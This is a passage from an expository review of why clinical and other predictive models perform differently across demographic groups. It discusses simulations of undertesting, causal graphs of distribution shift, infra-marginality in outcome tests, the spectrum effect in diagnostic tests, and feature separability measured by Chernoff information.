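Each simulated patient has ten features, drawn from the same distribution in both groups. A patient has the disease if the total of the ten values, each rounded up to the nearest fifth, exceeds 5. This rule defines a boundary in the space of features between sick and healthy patients. The researchers simulated the turned form of class-conditional difference by rotating this boundary for one group. They rotated it by between 0 and 180 degrees in two, four, six, eight or all ten dimensions, so that different combinations of features indicated the disease in that group.

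Doctors in the simulation test every patient whose score passes a threshold, and 5% of the rest. In the unrotated group the threshold is 5, so every sick patient gets a test. In the other group it ranges from 5 to 7. The researchers trained models on the flawed labels of 2,000 patients, then compared the models' predictions for 20,000 other patients with the true outcomes. They repeated this 100 times.

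Chang and colleagues expect no gap between groups when no positives are missed. Since the features and group membership fully determine the disease, a perfect ranking is possible, with an AUC of 1 within each group and across them. A model could find it given correct labels and enough data. Some missed positives would also do no harm if doctors always missed the patients with the lowest risk. The labels would then make borderline patients look healthier than they are but wouldn't change the order of patients. Chang and colleagues call this condition "parallel boundaries" because the line between tested and untested patients runs parallel to the line between sick and healthy ones.

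Rotation violates the condition. If doctors look for the symptoms typical of one group, some of the sickest patients in the other group will fall below the testing threshold. They will be recorded as healthy, and a model trained on those records will learn to associate their symptoms with being healthy. The table gives the median gaps, in percentage points, with four dimensions rotated.

| Rotation | AUC gap, testing threshold 5 | AUC gap, testing threshold 7 | Cross-group AUC gap, testing threshold 5 | Cross-group AUC gap, testing threshold 7 |
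|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.2 | 14.3 | 0.4 | 37.6 |
| 60° | 3.2 | 18.2 | 6.3 | 37.6 |
| 90° | 6.2 | 21.5 | 9.7 | 37.9 |
| 150° | 12.3 | 26.2 | 13.3 | 38.9 |
| 180° | 13.4 | 26.6 | 15.5 | 39.8 |

The AUC in the fully tested group was 0.977 throughout, so the AUC gap came entirely from the other group, whose AUC fell from 0.976 to 0.710. Rotation and undertesting each widened the gap, and together they widened it most. Rotating more dimensions generally widened it further.

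In the top row of the table, which has no rotation (0°) and therefore parallel boundaries, strict testing thresholds alone produced an AUC gap of 14.3 points, more than half of the largest gap in the table. According to the theorem, this gap should vanish as the amount of data grows without limit, but these models had 2,000 patients to learn from and very few confirmed cases in the undertested group. The gap also depends on the model's use of group membership. At 0° the groups differ only in who gets tested, so a group-blind model would perform equally well in both.

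Undertesting accounts for nearly all of the largest cross-group gaps. With the boundary unrotated (0°) and a testing threshold of 7, the undertested group's sick patients ranked above the other group's healthy patients in only 62% of pairs, while the other group's sick patients ranked above the undertested group's healthy patients in 99.9%. Rotating the boundary by 180° added only two percentage points to that gap.

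The left side of the table also does not isolate the effect of rotation, because rotation moves some sick patients below the testing threshold even when that threshold is 5, which creates missed positives. The 13.4-point gap at 180° may partly reflect the difficulty of learning two boundaries from limited data, but the design does not separate this from the effect of wrong labels.

The simulation keeps P(X) equal and varies P(Y | X), so it is an outcome shift rather than a pure presentation shift. By Bayes' rule, P(X | Y) then differs too. Prevalence can also change, because the boundary turns around a point slightly off the centre of the population. A half-turn in all ten dimensions has the same effect on the outcome as lowering the average feature value from 0.45 to 0.35, so fewer patients have the disease. Because the features determine the disease completely, the simulation excludes the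 gaps that arise when one group's disease is harder to detect.

In a companion experiment, Chang and colleagues simulated covariate shift by keeping the same boundary for both groups but giving one group higher feature values, and therefore more disease. When doctors undertested the high-risk group, the AUC gap grew from 0.7 to 5.0 points and the cross-group gap from 3.9 to 16.6. When they undertested the low-risk group, the AUC gap stayed at about one point because that group had few sick patients to miss.

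There is some evidence that the testing differences are real. In hospital records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Chang and colleagues found lower testing rates for Black patients than for white patients on seven of nine common tests. Doctors ordered a basic metabolic panel, a routine blood test, in 64% of Black patients' admissions and 71% of white patients'. These figures show disparate censorship but not undertesting, because the two groups may differ in risk. The simulation assumes that tests are always right and that doctors follow a sharp threshold, which real doctors do only approximately.

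### Changing the risk scores directly

A simulation can also skip the features and alter the scores directly. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, do this to test a method for finding patient subgroups in which a clinical risk model performs differently. They give each simulated patient a true risk and two yes-or-no characteristics, which divide the population into four subgroups. They distort the scores of patients with either or both characteristics by adding a constant to the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of the outcome.

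In one version, everyone in a subgroup gets the same increase, whatever their outcome. This makes the scores too high but leaves the order of patients within the subgroup unchanged. In the other versions, the increase goes only to patients who will have the outcome or only to those who won't. This moves the scores of positives and negatives closer together or further apart, which affects the ranking.

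The AUC ratio in the table below is the AUC among patients with both characteristics divided by the AUC among patients with neither. The calibration intercept compares predicted with observed risk, and a negative difference means the score overstates risk more among patients with both characteristics. These two columns are averages over 500 simulated datasets of 10,000 patients each. The last column is the share of 1,000-patient datasets in which the method detected any difference between subgroups. Every row except the first uses the largest distortion, which adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the affected patients with both characteristics.

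| Whose scores rise | AUC ratio | Difference in calibration intercept | Method detects a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1.002 | 0.001 | 5% |
| Everyone's | 1.002 | −0.500 | 94% |
| Patients with the outcome | 1.117 | −0.036 | 17% |
| Patients without the outcome | 0.855 | −0.464 | 63% |

Raising everyone's score ruins calibration but leaves the AUC ratio near 1, because the order of patients stays the same. Raising only the positives' scores clearly changes the AUC but hardly affects the calibration intercept. An audit that relies on one of these measures can therefore miss a difference that is obvious in the other. The detection method was based on differences in calibration in these simulations, which helps to explain why it found the change to the positives' scores so rarely. The comparison is not quite even, though, because raising everyone's score affects more patients than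 raising the scores of one outcome class.

The simulation changes scores based on the outcome, which a real model could not do because the outcome has not happened yet when the score is calculated. These changes stand in for features that predict the outcome better in one subgroup than in another. The simulation does not specify those features or train a model on them, so it cannot show whether a better model would remove the gap.

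### Synthetic scans and X-rays

Simulations with medical images have mostly examined a different problem, in which a model may use as a shortcut something that merely accompanies a disease, such as the mark of a particular hospital. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) adds two such shortcuts, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag, to chest X-rays from the large CheXpert collection. Both are correlated with the disease label, and together they create four known subgroups with known performance gaps. Methods for discovering hidden subgroups recovered all four. Comparing images with and without one of the marks, as a traditional subgroup analysis would, understated the gaps.

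Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, had much tighter control. They used a tool called SimBA to create 2,002 artificial three-dimensional brain scans by deforming a template of an average brain. A deformation in one region, the left insular cortex, represented the disease. A second deformation elsewhere marked membership of a group, which included 70% of the diseased brains and 30% of the healthy ones. The researchers made three versions of every brain, identical except that the group's mark was absent, close to the diseased region or far from it, so any change in the performance gap between groups from one version to another had to come from the mark.

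When the mark was close to the diseased region, the gap in true positive rates between the marked and unmarked groups grew by 22 percentage points, and the gap in false positive rates grew by 20. When the mark was far away, the gaps grew by 17 and 12 points. The model found more of the disease in the marked group but also raised more false alarms there. Pombal and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied the fraud rate, for a similar reason. About 70% of the marked group had the disease, against 30% of the unmarked group, and the mark let the model use that difference without an explicit group label. Reweighting the training images to cancel the link between mark and disease removed almost all of the added gap.

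Stanley and colleagues made the disease look alike in both groups by matching the size of its deformation, since a mismatch could itself have created a performance gap. Their experiment would simulate presentation shift if it dropped that control and equalised prevalence instead. A smaller deformation in one group, for example, would represent patients scanned at an earlier stage of disease.

An experiment using CIFAR-S may have come closer to simulating this difference by accident. CIFAR-S is a version of a standard collection of small object photographs in which some images are greyscale, and researchers use it to study how models pick up irrelevant cues. Jones and colleagues suggest that removing the colour also changes how the objects look. If colour helps to tell a frog from a deer, the greyscale group lacks some of the evidence, and a model may perform worse on it even without relying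 on an irrelevant cue.

The main limitation of the image simulations is their lack of realism. SimBA's groups do not represent any actual population. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, adds that experts have to choose the brain regions where the disease and the group's mark appear. Image generators that take a patient's demographics as input could make the groups more realistic, but they have to learn from real images, which are scarce for the smallest groups. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) finds that synthetic images of minority patients can show in which groups a classifier performs better or worse, but not how well it performs in any of them.

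## The view that gaps are expected even from the best predictor

Someone who audits a real system and finds a performance gap between groups has to decide whether the model is at fault. Pfohl and colleagues argue that a gap on its own is poor evidence of a fault. They consider the best possible predictor, which more data could not improve. If even this predictor performs differently in two groups, a gap in an ordinary model may have the same cause.

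### Four causal graphs

Pfohl and colleagues draw a causal graph for each kind of shift. An ordinary arrow runs from cause to effect. A double-headed arrow stands for an unmeasured factor, such as access to a doctor, that differs between the groups and affects the features X or the outcome Y. They use double-headed arrows for group membership because they do not treat it as a cause of X or Y.

| Setting | Graph | What group membership adds to a prediction |
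|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | A ↔ X → Y | Nothing, once we know X |
| Outcome shift | X → Y ↔ A | Information about Y that X lacks |
| Label shift | A ↔ Y → X | Information about Y that X lacks |
| Presentation shift | Y → X ↔ A | Nothing by itself, but information about Y once we know X |

Under covariate shift, the group A is related to the outcome Y only through the features X, so adding A to a model that already uses X does not improve its predictions. Under label shift, A is related to X only through Y, so the features are independent of the group among people with the same outcome.

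Presentation shift is less obvious. Because prevalence is equal, a patient's sex alone does not change the probability of disease, but it does once the X-ray is known. If doctors diagnose men late, most sick men have heavy damage by the time of the scan, so a faint shadow is weaker evidence of disease in a man than in a woman. In general, when two things both affect a third, knowing the third makes each informative about the other.

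### What the best predictor guarantees

Calibration is equal if people with the same score have the same risk regardless of group. Error rates are equal if people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in every group, so that the true and false positive rates match at every threshold. The table lists the cases in which Pfohl and colleagues find that the graph and optimal prediction together guarantee equal calibration or equal error rates.

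| Setting | Equal calibration, group-blind | Equal calibration, group-aware | Equal error rates, group-blind | Equal error rates, group-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome shift | No | Yes | No | No |
| Label shift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Presentation shift | No | Yes | No | No |

A group-aware best predictor is always equally calibrated across groups, because it returns the true risk for each combination of features and group. Equal error rates are guaranteed only for a group-blind model under label shift, and even there, accuracy and precision can differ with prevalence. Equality on every measure of performance would require scores and outcomes to have the same joint distribution in both groups, which optimal prediction does not guarantee in any of the settings. "No" in the table means that equality is not guaranteed, but two groups can still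 match on a measure by coincidence, as they did on accuracy in the example of mild and severe signs.

The exam example is a case of presentation shift in which only the negatives' scores differ between the groups. If the groups are the same size, the best group-blind predictor gives everyone who scores 2 a 27% chance of being a positive. The best group-aware predictor gives the true chances, 50% in group 1 and 18% in group 0, so the group-blind prediction is too low for group 1 and too high for group 0. The next table shows how each predictor performs when it marks everyone with at least a 50% chance as positive.

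| Best predictor | Group | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind | 1 | 95.4% | 1.0% | 97.2% |
| Group-blind | 0 | 95.4% | 9.4% | 93.0% |
| Group-aware | 1 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Group-aware | 0 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 93.3% |

Giving the predictor group membership as an input raises accuracy in both groups and corrects the calibration. It narrows the gap in false positive rates from 8.4 points to 4.4, but it slightly widens the accuracy gap, from 4.2 points to 4.4, and creates a gap in true positive rates. An auditor who looked only at the gaps in accuracy or in true positive rates would prefer the group-blind predictor, even though it is less accurate in both groups.

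Pfohl and colleagues point out that when the features identify the group almost perfectly, the best group-blind and group-aware predictors nearly coincide. Chest X-rays come close to this for sex. Under label shift, the one setting that guarantees equal error rates, sick men and sick women would have the same distribution of X-rays, as would healthy men and healthy women. An X-ray could then reveal a patient's sex only through the difference in prevalence. Real X-rays reveal more than that, so they cannot fit label shift exactly, though a model that ignored the signs of sex might still have nearly equal error rates.

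According to Pfohl and colleagues, the gap in a group-blind model disappears under covariate shift if we compare groups with the same mix of features, and under label shift if we compare groups with the same prevalence. Under presentation shift, neither comparison is enough to remove the gap. For the best group-aware predictor, however, the gap always depends only on how the true risks are distributed within each group.

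### People far from the threshold

Economists and statisticians ran into the same problem when trying to detect discrimination by people. A common method, the outcome test, compares how often decisions about each group succeed. If police searches of one group turn up contraband less often, that suggests officers search that group on weaker suspicion. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which this inference is wrong. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers can tell which drivers have the higher chance, and they search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50% of the time, even though officers apply the same threshold to both groups.

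Error rates behave the same way. If a fifth of each group belongs to the riskier type, the officers search 6% of innocent white drivers and 11% of innocent Black drivers. Nobody in the example has a risk near 10%, so the gap cannot come from how officers treat borderline cases. This is the problem of infra-marginality. Fairness in the sense of a single standard concerns people at the margin, close to the threshold, but success and error rates average over everyone, including people far from it.

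The formulas make this explicit. Let g(r) be the density of people in a group whose true risk is r, and let t be the threshold. Then

true positive rate = ∫ₜ¹ r g(r) dr / ∫₀¹ r g(r) dr

false positive rate = ∫ₜ¹ (1 − r) g(r) dr / ∫₀¹ (1 − r) g(r) dr

Among people with risk r, a share r will have the outcome and a share 1 − r will not. Each rate is the share of the relevant people in the group who are above the threshold, so changing g at any level of risk can change the rate even if t stays the same.

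A gap can even suggest that officers are harsher on one group when they are actually harsher on the other. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations with identical statistics. In both, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. In the first situation, the search threshold is 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, so officers are harsher on the red group, as the figures suggest. In the second, it is 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, so officers are harsher on the blue group. The figures are the same because the blue drivers' risks are more spread out in the second situation, which makes the guilty easier to tell from the innocent. Simoiu and colleagues suggest that such a difference might arise if innocent people who expect discrimination act as nervously as guilty people do, which would be a class-conditional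 difference with an unjust cause.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, apply the argument to algorithms. They trained a model on the COMPAS data to predict rearrest for a violent offence, which happened to 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants. The model's AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, yet at a threshold of 25% the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They then deliberately made the model worse by merging low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into larger and larger groups and assigning each member the group's average risk. The false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance.

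A false positive rate can also fall without any change for existing defendants. Suppose judges detain 200 of 1,000 defendants who would not reoffend, a rate of 20%. Police then begin arresting people for minor drug offences, which brings in another 1,000 defendants who would not reoffend, and judges release them all. The rate drops to 10%, although the original 200 are still in jail and the new arrests have harmed the community. Corbett-Davies and Goel use a similar hypothetical case to warn against treating the false positive rate as a measure of a group's welfare.

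In an expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) use an example where people's interests conflict less. They estimated diabetes risk from age, body mass index and race for about 15,000 American adults. If a doctor offers a blood test to everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, the false positive rate is 79% among Asian Americans and 67% among white Americans. A low threshold suits both groups because the test is inexpensive and early treatment is valuable. Equalising the rates would mean testing some people at lower risk while passing over others at higher risk. Leaving race out of the model does not help either, because Asian patients have more diabetes than white patients of the same age and body mass index. The nominal 1.5% threshold then works like a threshold of about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients.

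Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that, for almost every set of risk distributions with continuous densities, the policy that is best for each individual has unequal false positive rates across groups. "Almost every" is a technical term here, meaning that the exceptions are so rare that a tiny change to the distributions would make the rates unequal. The theorem assumes that the policy uses group membership where it is informative, so it does not contradict the guarantee for group-blind models under label shift. It also does not specify the size of the gap, which could be a tenth of a percentage point or 20 points, so an auditor still has reason to investigate a large one.

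### The spectrum effect in medicine

Doctors had seen the same thing in tests that involve no machine learning. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, explained that many tests had proved worthless after an optimistic start partly because the original studies had included too narrow a range of sick and healthy patients. Medical papers report a test's sensitivity (its true positive rate) and specificity (one minus its false positive rate). Both vary with the mix of patients, though textbook calculations often treat them as fixed properties of the test. Researchers call this variation spectrum bias or the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer "effect" because the variation is inherent in testing different people.

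Usher-Smith and colleagues start from the fact that many diseases are a matter of degree. For example, a patient has diabetes if fasting blood sugar is above a cut-off, and a test measures blood sugar with some error. People just above the cut-off are the easiest to miss, so sensitivity depends on what share of the sick are mild cases. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations with the same measurement process. The trait followed a single bell curve in one, with many people near the cut-off, and had two separate peaks in the other. When 20% of people in each population had the disease, sensitivity was 85% and specificity was 95% in the single-peaked population, compared with 98% and 99% in the other. Because prevalence was the same in both, this comparison has the form of a presentation shift, although they do not use that term.

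*Limitations of sensitivity, specificity, likelihood ratio, and Bayes' theorem* (Moons, van Es and colleagues, 1997) reports real data by sex from 295 patients with chest pain in Rotterdam. Each patient pedalled an exercise bicycle while a machine recorded the heart's electrical activity. Every patient also had an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries, whatever the result of the exercise test, which matters because confirming the diagnosis only after a positive test can distort sensitivity. The cardiologists who read the X-rays did not know the exercise results.

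The exercise test used one cut-off for everyone. It detected 64% of the men with coronary artery disease but only 30% of the women with it. Specificity was 89% in men and 97% in women, so women were less likely to test positive whether or not they were ill. A positive result was stronger evidence of disease in women (likelihood ratio 10.7) than in men (5.5), but the figure for women is very uncertain because only one healthy woman tested positive.

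Severity accounts for some of the gap. Sensitivity was 39% in patients with one diseased artery and 77% in patients with three. The full text in Moons's doctoral thesis reports a regression that held other characteristics equal and found that the odds of a positive test among the sick were 7.6 times as high for men as for women. Adjusting for whether several arteries were diseased reduced the ratio to 3.0. The drop suggests that the men had more extensive disease, but that this doesn't explain the whole difference in sensitivity. The exact split is doubtful because the study included only 37 sick women and the confidence interval given for the 3.0 excludes 3.0, so it is evidently a misprint.

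Larger samples show a smaller gap. *Imaging Tests, Provocative Tests, Including Exercise Testing in Women*, a review, cites a meta-analysis of 3,721 women that put the exercise test's sensitivity at 61% and specificity at 70%, with both about 10% higher in men. Unlike the Rotterdam figures, these show the test performing worse in women on both measures. The review attributes missed disease partly to women's lower exercise tolerance, since a heart under less strain shows fewer signs of disease, and partly to the traditional cut-off. Nobody trained the exercise test on an unbalanced dataset, so its gap shows that differences between patients can produce unequal sensitivity under a fixed rule, though not that the rule was the best one available for women.

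A gap can be explained entirely by the mix of patients and still reflect a fault in the rule. *Maximizing Equity in Acute Coronary Syndrome Screening across Sociodemographic Characteristics of Patients* (2023) reports that a hospital protocol for spotting possible heart attacks, which relies on a sharp age limit, detected none of the cases in patients under 65 and more than 90% of those in older patients. Its sensitivity was 37% among Black patients and over 60% among white and Asian patients, largely because the groups had different age structures. Age structure matters here because the protocol misses cases in younger patients, which is a defect in the protocol itself.

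### What the argument assumes

The main objection is that the best predictor of the recorded data may predict real outcomes poorly. Pfohl and colleagues accept this and restrict their claim to cases where the labels are accurate, the data represent the people the model will be used on, and accurate prediction for every group serves the purpose of the decision. They caution against taking these assumptions for granted.

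If labels are wrong more often in one group, a model can predict them perfectly and still repeat the errors. It will look perfectly calibrated because it is checked against the same wrong labels. Corbett-Davies and Goel raise this problem with their own example, noting that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, so predictions of arrest can overstate the risk that Black defendants will reoffend. They chose violent offences partly because researchers believe those arrest records are less distorted, but rearrest is still a stand-in for reoffending.

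Unrepresentative data cause a similar problem. According to Pfohl and colleagues, a group-aware model that is optimal on the collected data can lose its equal calibration in the wider population if a person's chance of entering the dataset depends on both the outcome and either the features or the group. This could happen if a hospital recorded mild cases for one group but only severe cases for another. Detecting the problem requires some knowledge of how people came to be in the data.

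Accurate risk estimates are most clearly enough for making a decision when people at higher risk benefit more from treatment and treatment is available to everyone who should have it. Diabetes screening roughly meets these conditions, but university admissions do not, because places are limited and people disagree about what admissions are for. Corbett-Davies and colleagues concede that agreement about the goal may be the exception, but they maintain that equal error rates are a poor way to settle the disagreement.

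Pfohl and colleagues derive their main results for the best possible predictors. Real models fall short of these, often by more in groups with little training data. Pfohl and colleagues leave it to future work to separate the error caused by this shortfall from the error that even the best predictor would make. Their results therefore show that a gap between groups does not by itself mean the model is at fault, but they do not show that the best predictor would have any particular gap seen in a real model.

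A predictor is the best possible only for a given set of inputs. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that judges loan applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white applicants within each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated for both groups, and no predictor restricted to neighbourhoods could do better. The bank could still use these scores to turn away nearly all Black applicants, including many whose incomes and credit histories would have qualified them for a loan.

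## The view that less informative features are the injustice

The bank that judges applicants only by neighbourhood is at fault for the inputs it uses. Dutta and colleagues apply the same reasoning to any classifier whose features separate positives from negatives less well in one group than in another. They treat the lower separability as a defect to repair. The case for this view is strongest when an institution chose, recorded or measured the features in a way that suits a different group.

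### Features that suit one group better

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a legal analysis, gives the example of US employers who look for graduates of famous, expensive universities. If members of some racial groups rarely attend these universities, most good candidates from those groups will lack the sign employers look for.

A feature is often more useful for predicting the outcome in one group than in another. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) examined 400 combinations of a US state, a division by sex or race, and a single feature such as age or education. For each combination, it divided the most that the feature could reduce prediction error in one group by the most it could in the other. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally useful for both groups. The ratios ranged from 0.04 to 3.48, with a median of 0.80.

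Sometimes the feature is the same for everyone, but the answers are less reliable in one group. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States. White participants who reported a family history had 1.74 times the odds of developing the cancer within ten years. Black participants had about the same odds whether or not they reported a family history (an odds ratio of 0.98). They more often did not know their family history and less often reported a case in the family, although they developed the cancer slightly more often than White participants. Zink and colleagues conclude that unreliable reporting is an important part of the explanation. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* found that the completeness of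 family history in the records of 522,105 primary care patients also varied with sex, race, ethnicity and language.

Adding race as a model input corrected the underestimation of Black participants' risk, but raised their AUC only from 0.608 to 0.611. The model can learn to give less weight to a doubtful answer, but it cannot recover the true one. White participants' AUC was only slightly higher, at 0.613, so one badly recorded feature among many does not necessarily produce a visible gap in performance.

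Credit scores show a larger gap. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) combined credit records for 50 million US consumers with data on mortgages and demographics. A widely used score predicted default with an AUC 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others. Many minority or low-income applicants have thin files, which cover only a few loans or a few years. Training a separate model for each group barely narrowed the gap, even with machine learning models that used hundreds of features. Differences in what the files contained explained about half of the gap.

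A lower AUC could also mean that true default risks are less spread out in one group. Blattner and Nelson therefore built a model of mortgage lending in which the distribution of true risk can differ between groups. They still estimated that the standard deviation of the noise in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. When they simulated equalising the noise, assuming that both risk and noise are normally distributed, the disparity in approval rates fell by about half. The complaint has moral force because people whom lenders turned away in the past have shorter credit records today, which makes it harder for lenders to recognise the good borrowers among them.

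### A noisier record of the same traits

Dutta and colleagues describe such cases with a distinction from *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016). The construct space contains the traits that a decision is about, such as ability, and the observed space contains what an institution can record, such as exam scores. The mapping from traits to recorded features may add more noise for a disadvantaged group because of past differences in opportunity. Dutta and colleagues assume that the outcome labels are correct, so any fault in their model lies in the features.

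Chernoff information measures how little the features of positives and negatives overlap. It is zero when both have the same distribution, and it grows as the overlap shrinks. If P₁ is the distribution of features among a group's positives and P₀ the distribution among its negatives, then

C(P₀, P₁) = −log [min Σₓ P₀(x)¹⁻ᵘ P₁(x)ᵘ], with the minimum over all u between 0 and 1

Each term in the sum is a weighted geometric mean of two probabilities, so a feature value contributes much only if it is common among both positives and negatives. The formula uses the weight u that makes this total overlap smallest.

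For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation and means d standard deviations apart, the formula simplifies to d²/8. In the exam example, the means are 4 apart in group 1 and 3 apart in group 0, so the Chernoff information is 2 in group 1 and 9/8 in group 0. If everyone sits n independent exams of the same kind, the error rate of the best classifier shrinks roughly as e⁻ⁿᶜ, where C is the Chernoff information. Nine exams in group 1 are exactly as informative as sixteen in group 0.

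### Why equal miss rates cost accuracy

The miss rate is the share of positives whom a classifier wrongly rejects. In their Theorem 1, Dutta and colleagues show that if the groups are equally separable, the most accurate classifier for each group also satisfies their test of equal miss rates. If the groups are not equally separable, a classifier that passes the test is less accurate than it could be in at least one group.

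The proof uses exponents, which approximate the negative logarithm of each error rate, so a higher exponent means fewer errors. If half of each group is positive, the exponents for misses and false positives both equal the group's Chernoff information at its most accurate threshold. Moving the threshold raises one exponent and lowers the other, and accuracy depends mainly on the lower one. At their most accurate thresholds, both exponents are 2 for group 1 and 9/8 for group 0, so the miss exponents can match only if at least one group's threshold is moved.

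| Thresholds | Miss rate, group 0 | Miss rate, group 1 | Accuracy, group 0 | Accuracy, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each group (2.5 and 2) | 6.7% | 2.3% | 93.3% | 97.7% |
| 2 for both | 2.3% | 2.3% | 90.9% | 97.7% |
| 2.5 for both | 6.7% | 6.7% | 93.3% | 96.3% |

Using a threshold of 2 for both groups lowers group 0's false positive exponent from 9/8 to 1/2. Using 2.5 for both makes group 1 worse off without helping anyone in group 0.

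The theorem is about exponents, so it does not always hold for the miss rates themselves. Suppose 80% of sick people in each of two groups have severe signs of a disease, as do 20% of healthy people in one group and 5% in the other. If half of each group is sick, the most accurate rule for both groups is to classify people with severe signs as sick, which misses 20% of the sick people in each group. The groups differ in separability, but their miss rates are equal without any loss of accuracy.

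### Ideal data and the assumption behind it

Dutta and colleagues argue that accuracy on biased data is the wrong measure. They prove in Theorem 2 that there are always ideal distributions for the less separable group that make the trade-off disappear. On this ideal data, the group is as separable as the other one, and the classifier that gave up accuracy to equalise miss rates becomes the most accurate. In the exam example, the ideal data would lower the average score of group 0's negatives from 1 to 0 and leave the average for its positives at 4. A threshold of 2 would then be best for both groups, with an accuracy of 97.7% in each.

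Such distributions exist regardless of what caused the difference in separability, so their existence is not evidence that the recorded data are biased. Dutta and colleagues point out that they are also not unique. Group 0's negatives could instead average 1 and its positives 3, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The means would again be four standard deviations apart, and 2 would again be the best threshold.

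If the first ideal is right, the exam scores group 0's negatives a point too high. If the second is right, it scores the group's positives a point too high, and all of the group's scores are too noisy. Dutta and colleagues suggest choosing ideal distributions as close as possible to the recorded ones, but the closest distributions need not be the true ones.

The ideal data represent people's true traits only if both groups are as separable in those traits as the more separable group is in the recorded data, an assumption that Dutta and colleagues acknowledge. Recorded data alone cannot confirm it. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* treats such assumptions as axioms. "We're all equal" assumes that groups do not differ in their true traits, which the paper calls the construct space, while "what you see is what you get" assumes that the recorded data represent those traits accurately. *Avoiding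 Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) notes that people have to assume one or the other because the construct space is usually unmeasurable.

Which assumption to make can depend on the purpose of the decision. A university that selects for readiness at admission might trust its records, while one that wants to offset unequal opportunities might assume that groups had equal potential at birth. The same exam scores are compatible with both assumptions.

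### When another feature helps

Whichever ideal is right, better features can raise separability in the real data. According to Theorem 3, a new feature X′ raises group 0's Chernoff information exactly when it carries information about the outcome that the existing features lack:

I(X′; Y | X, A = 0) > 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which is zero exactly when X′ and Y are independent among members of the group with the same X. Converting exam scores into percentiles would therefore add no information about Y. In an example from Dutta and colleagues, a second feature raises group 0's Chernoff information from 9/8 to 5/4. The group's negatives average 1 on this feature and its positives average 2, with a standard deviation of 1 and independent noise.

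That is only a seventh of the way to group 1's value of 2. Group 0's best accuracy rises from 93.3% to 94.3%. If its miss rate is set to match group 1's 2.3%, its false positive rate falls from 15.9% to 12.3%. To close the gap in separability, the new feature would have to separate group 0's positives and negatives by about 2.6 standard deviations.

If the university collects the feature for everyone, separability may rise in group 1 too, and the gap may remain. Dutta and colleagues would then raise the standard for the ideal data, so their ideal depends on what people have measured so far.

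### Bias, variance and noise

New features are the wrong remedy for some gaps. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts by imagining that someone trains the same kind of model many times on fresh samples. Bias (B) is the error that arises because the model's typical prediction differs from the best possible one. Variance (V) is the error that arises because predictions change from one training sample to the next. Noise (N) is the error that even the best possible predictor makes. The gap between two groups is then

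gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

A difference in bias between groups calls for a more flexible model, a difference in variance calls for more training data, and a difference in noise calls for new features. If noise differs between the groups, a model using the existing features can close the performance gap only by adding bias or variance, which makes its predictions worse than they could be for at least one group.

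Chen and colleagues applied this to census records of 32,561 people, using a random forest to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap in miss rates between men and women shrank by 40%. Much of the gap in the small sample therefore came from too little training data, not from how informative the features were. They estimated by extrapolation that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in miss rates and 8 in false positive rates.

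Chen and colleagues also looked for the group with the largest gap. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. They suggest that the recorded features may explain pay better for male managers than for female managers. If so, dividing the managerial category more finely could help.

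Noise is hard to estimate and differs from low separability. One method put the noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, so income was more predictable for women, the lower-paid group. But prevalence affects these figures. Outside management, 26% of men and 9% of women earned more than $50,000, so a rule that predicts a low income for everyone would be wrong almost three times as often for men.

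Chen and colleagues predicted deaths from the notes of 25,879 intensive care patients, and prevalence is a less likely explanation for the differences in error rates they found. Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%), but the model's error rates for them were very different. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate of any group although they made up only 3.4% of the sample, so a shortage of data alone cannot explain the ranking. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, so cancer is a natural place to look for better features.

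### When the same noise affects groups differently

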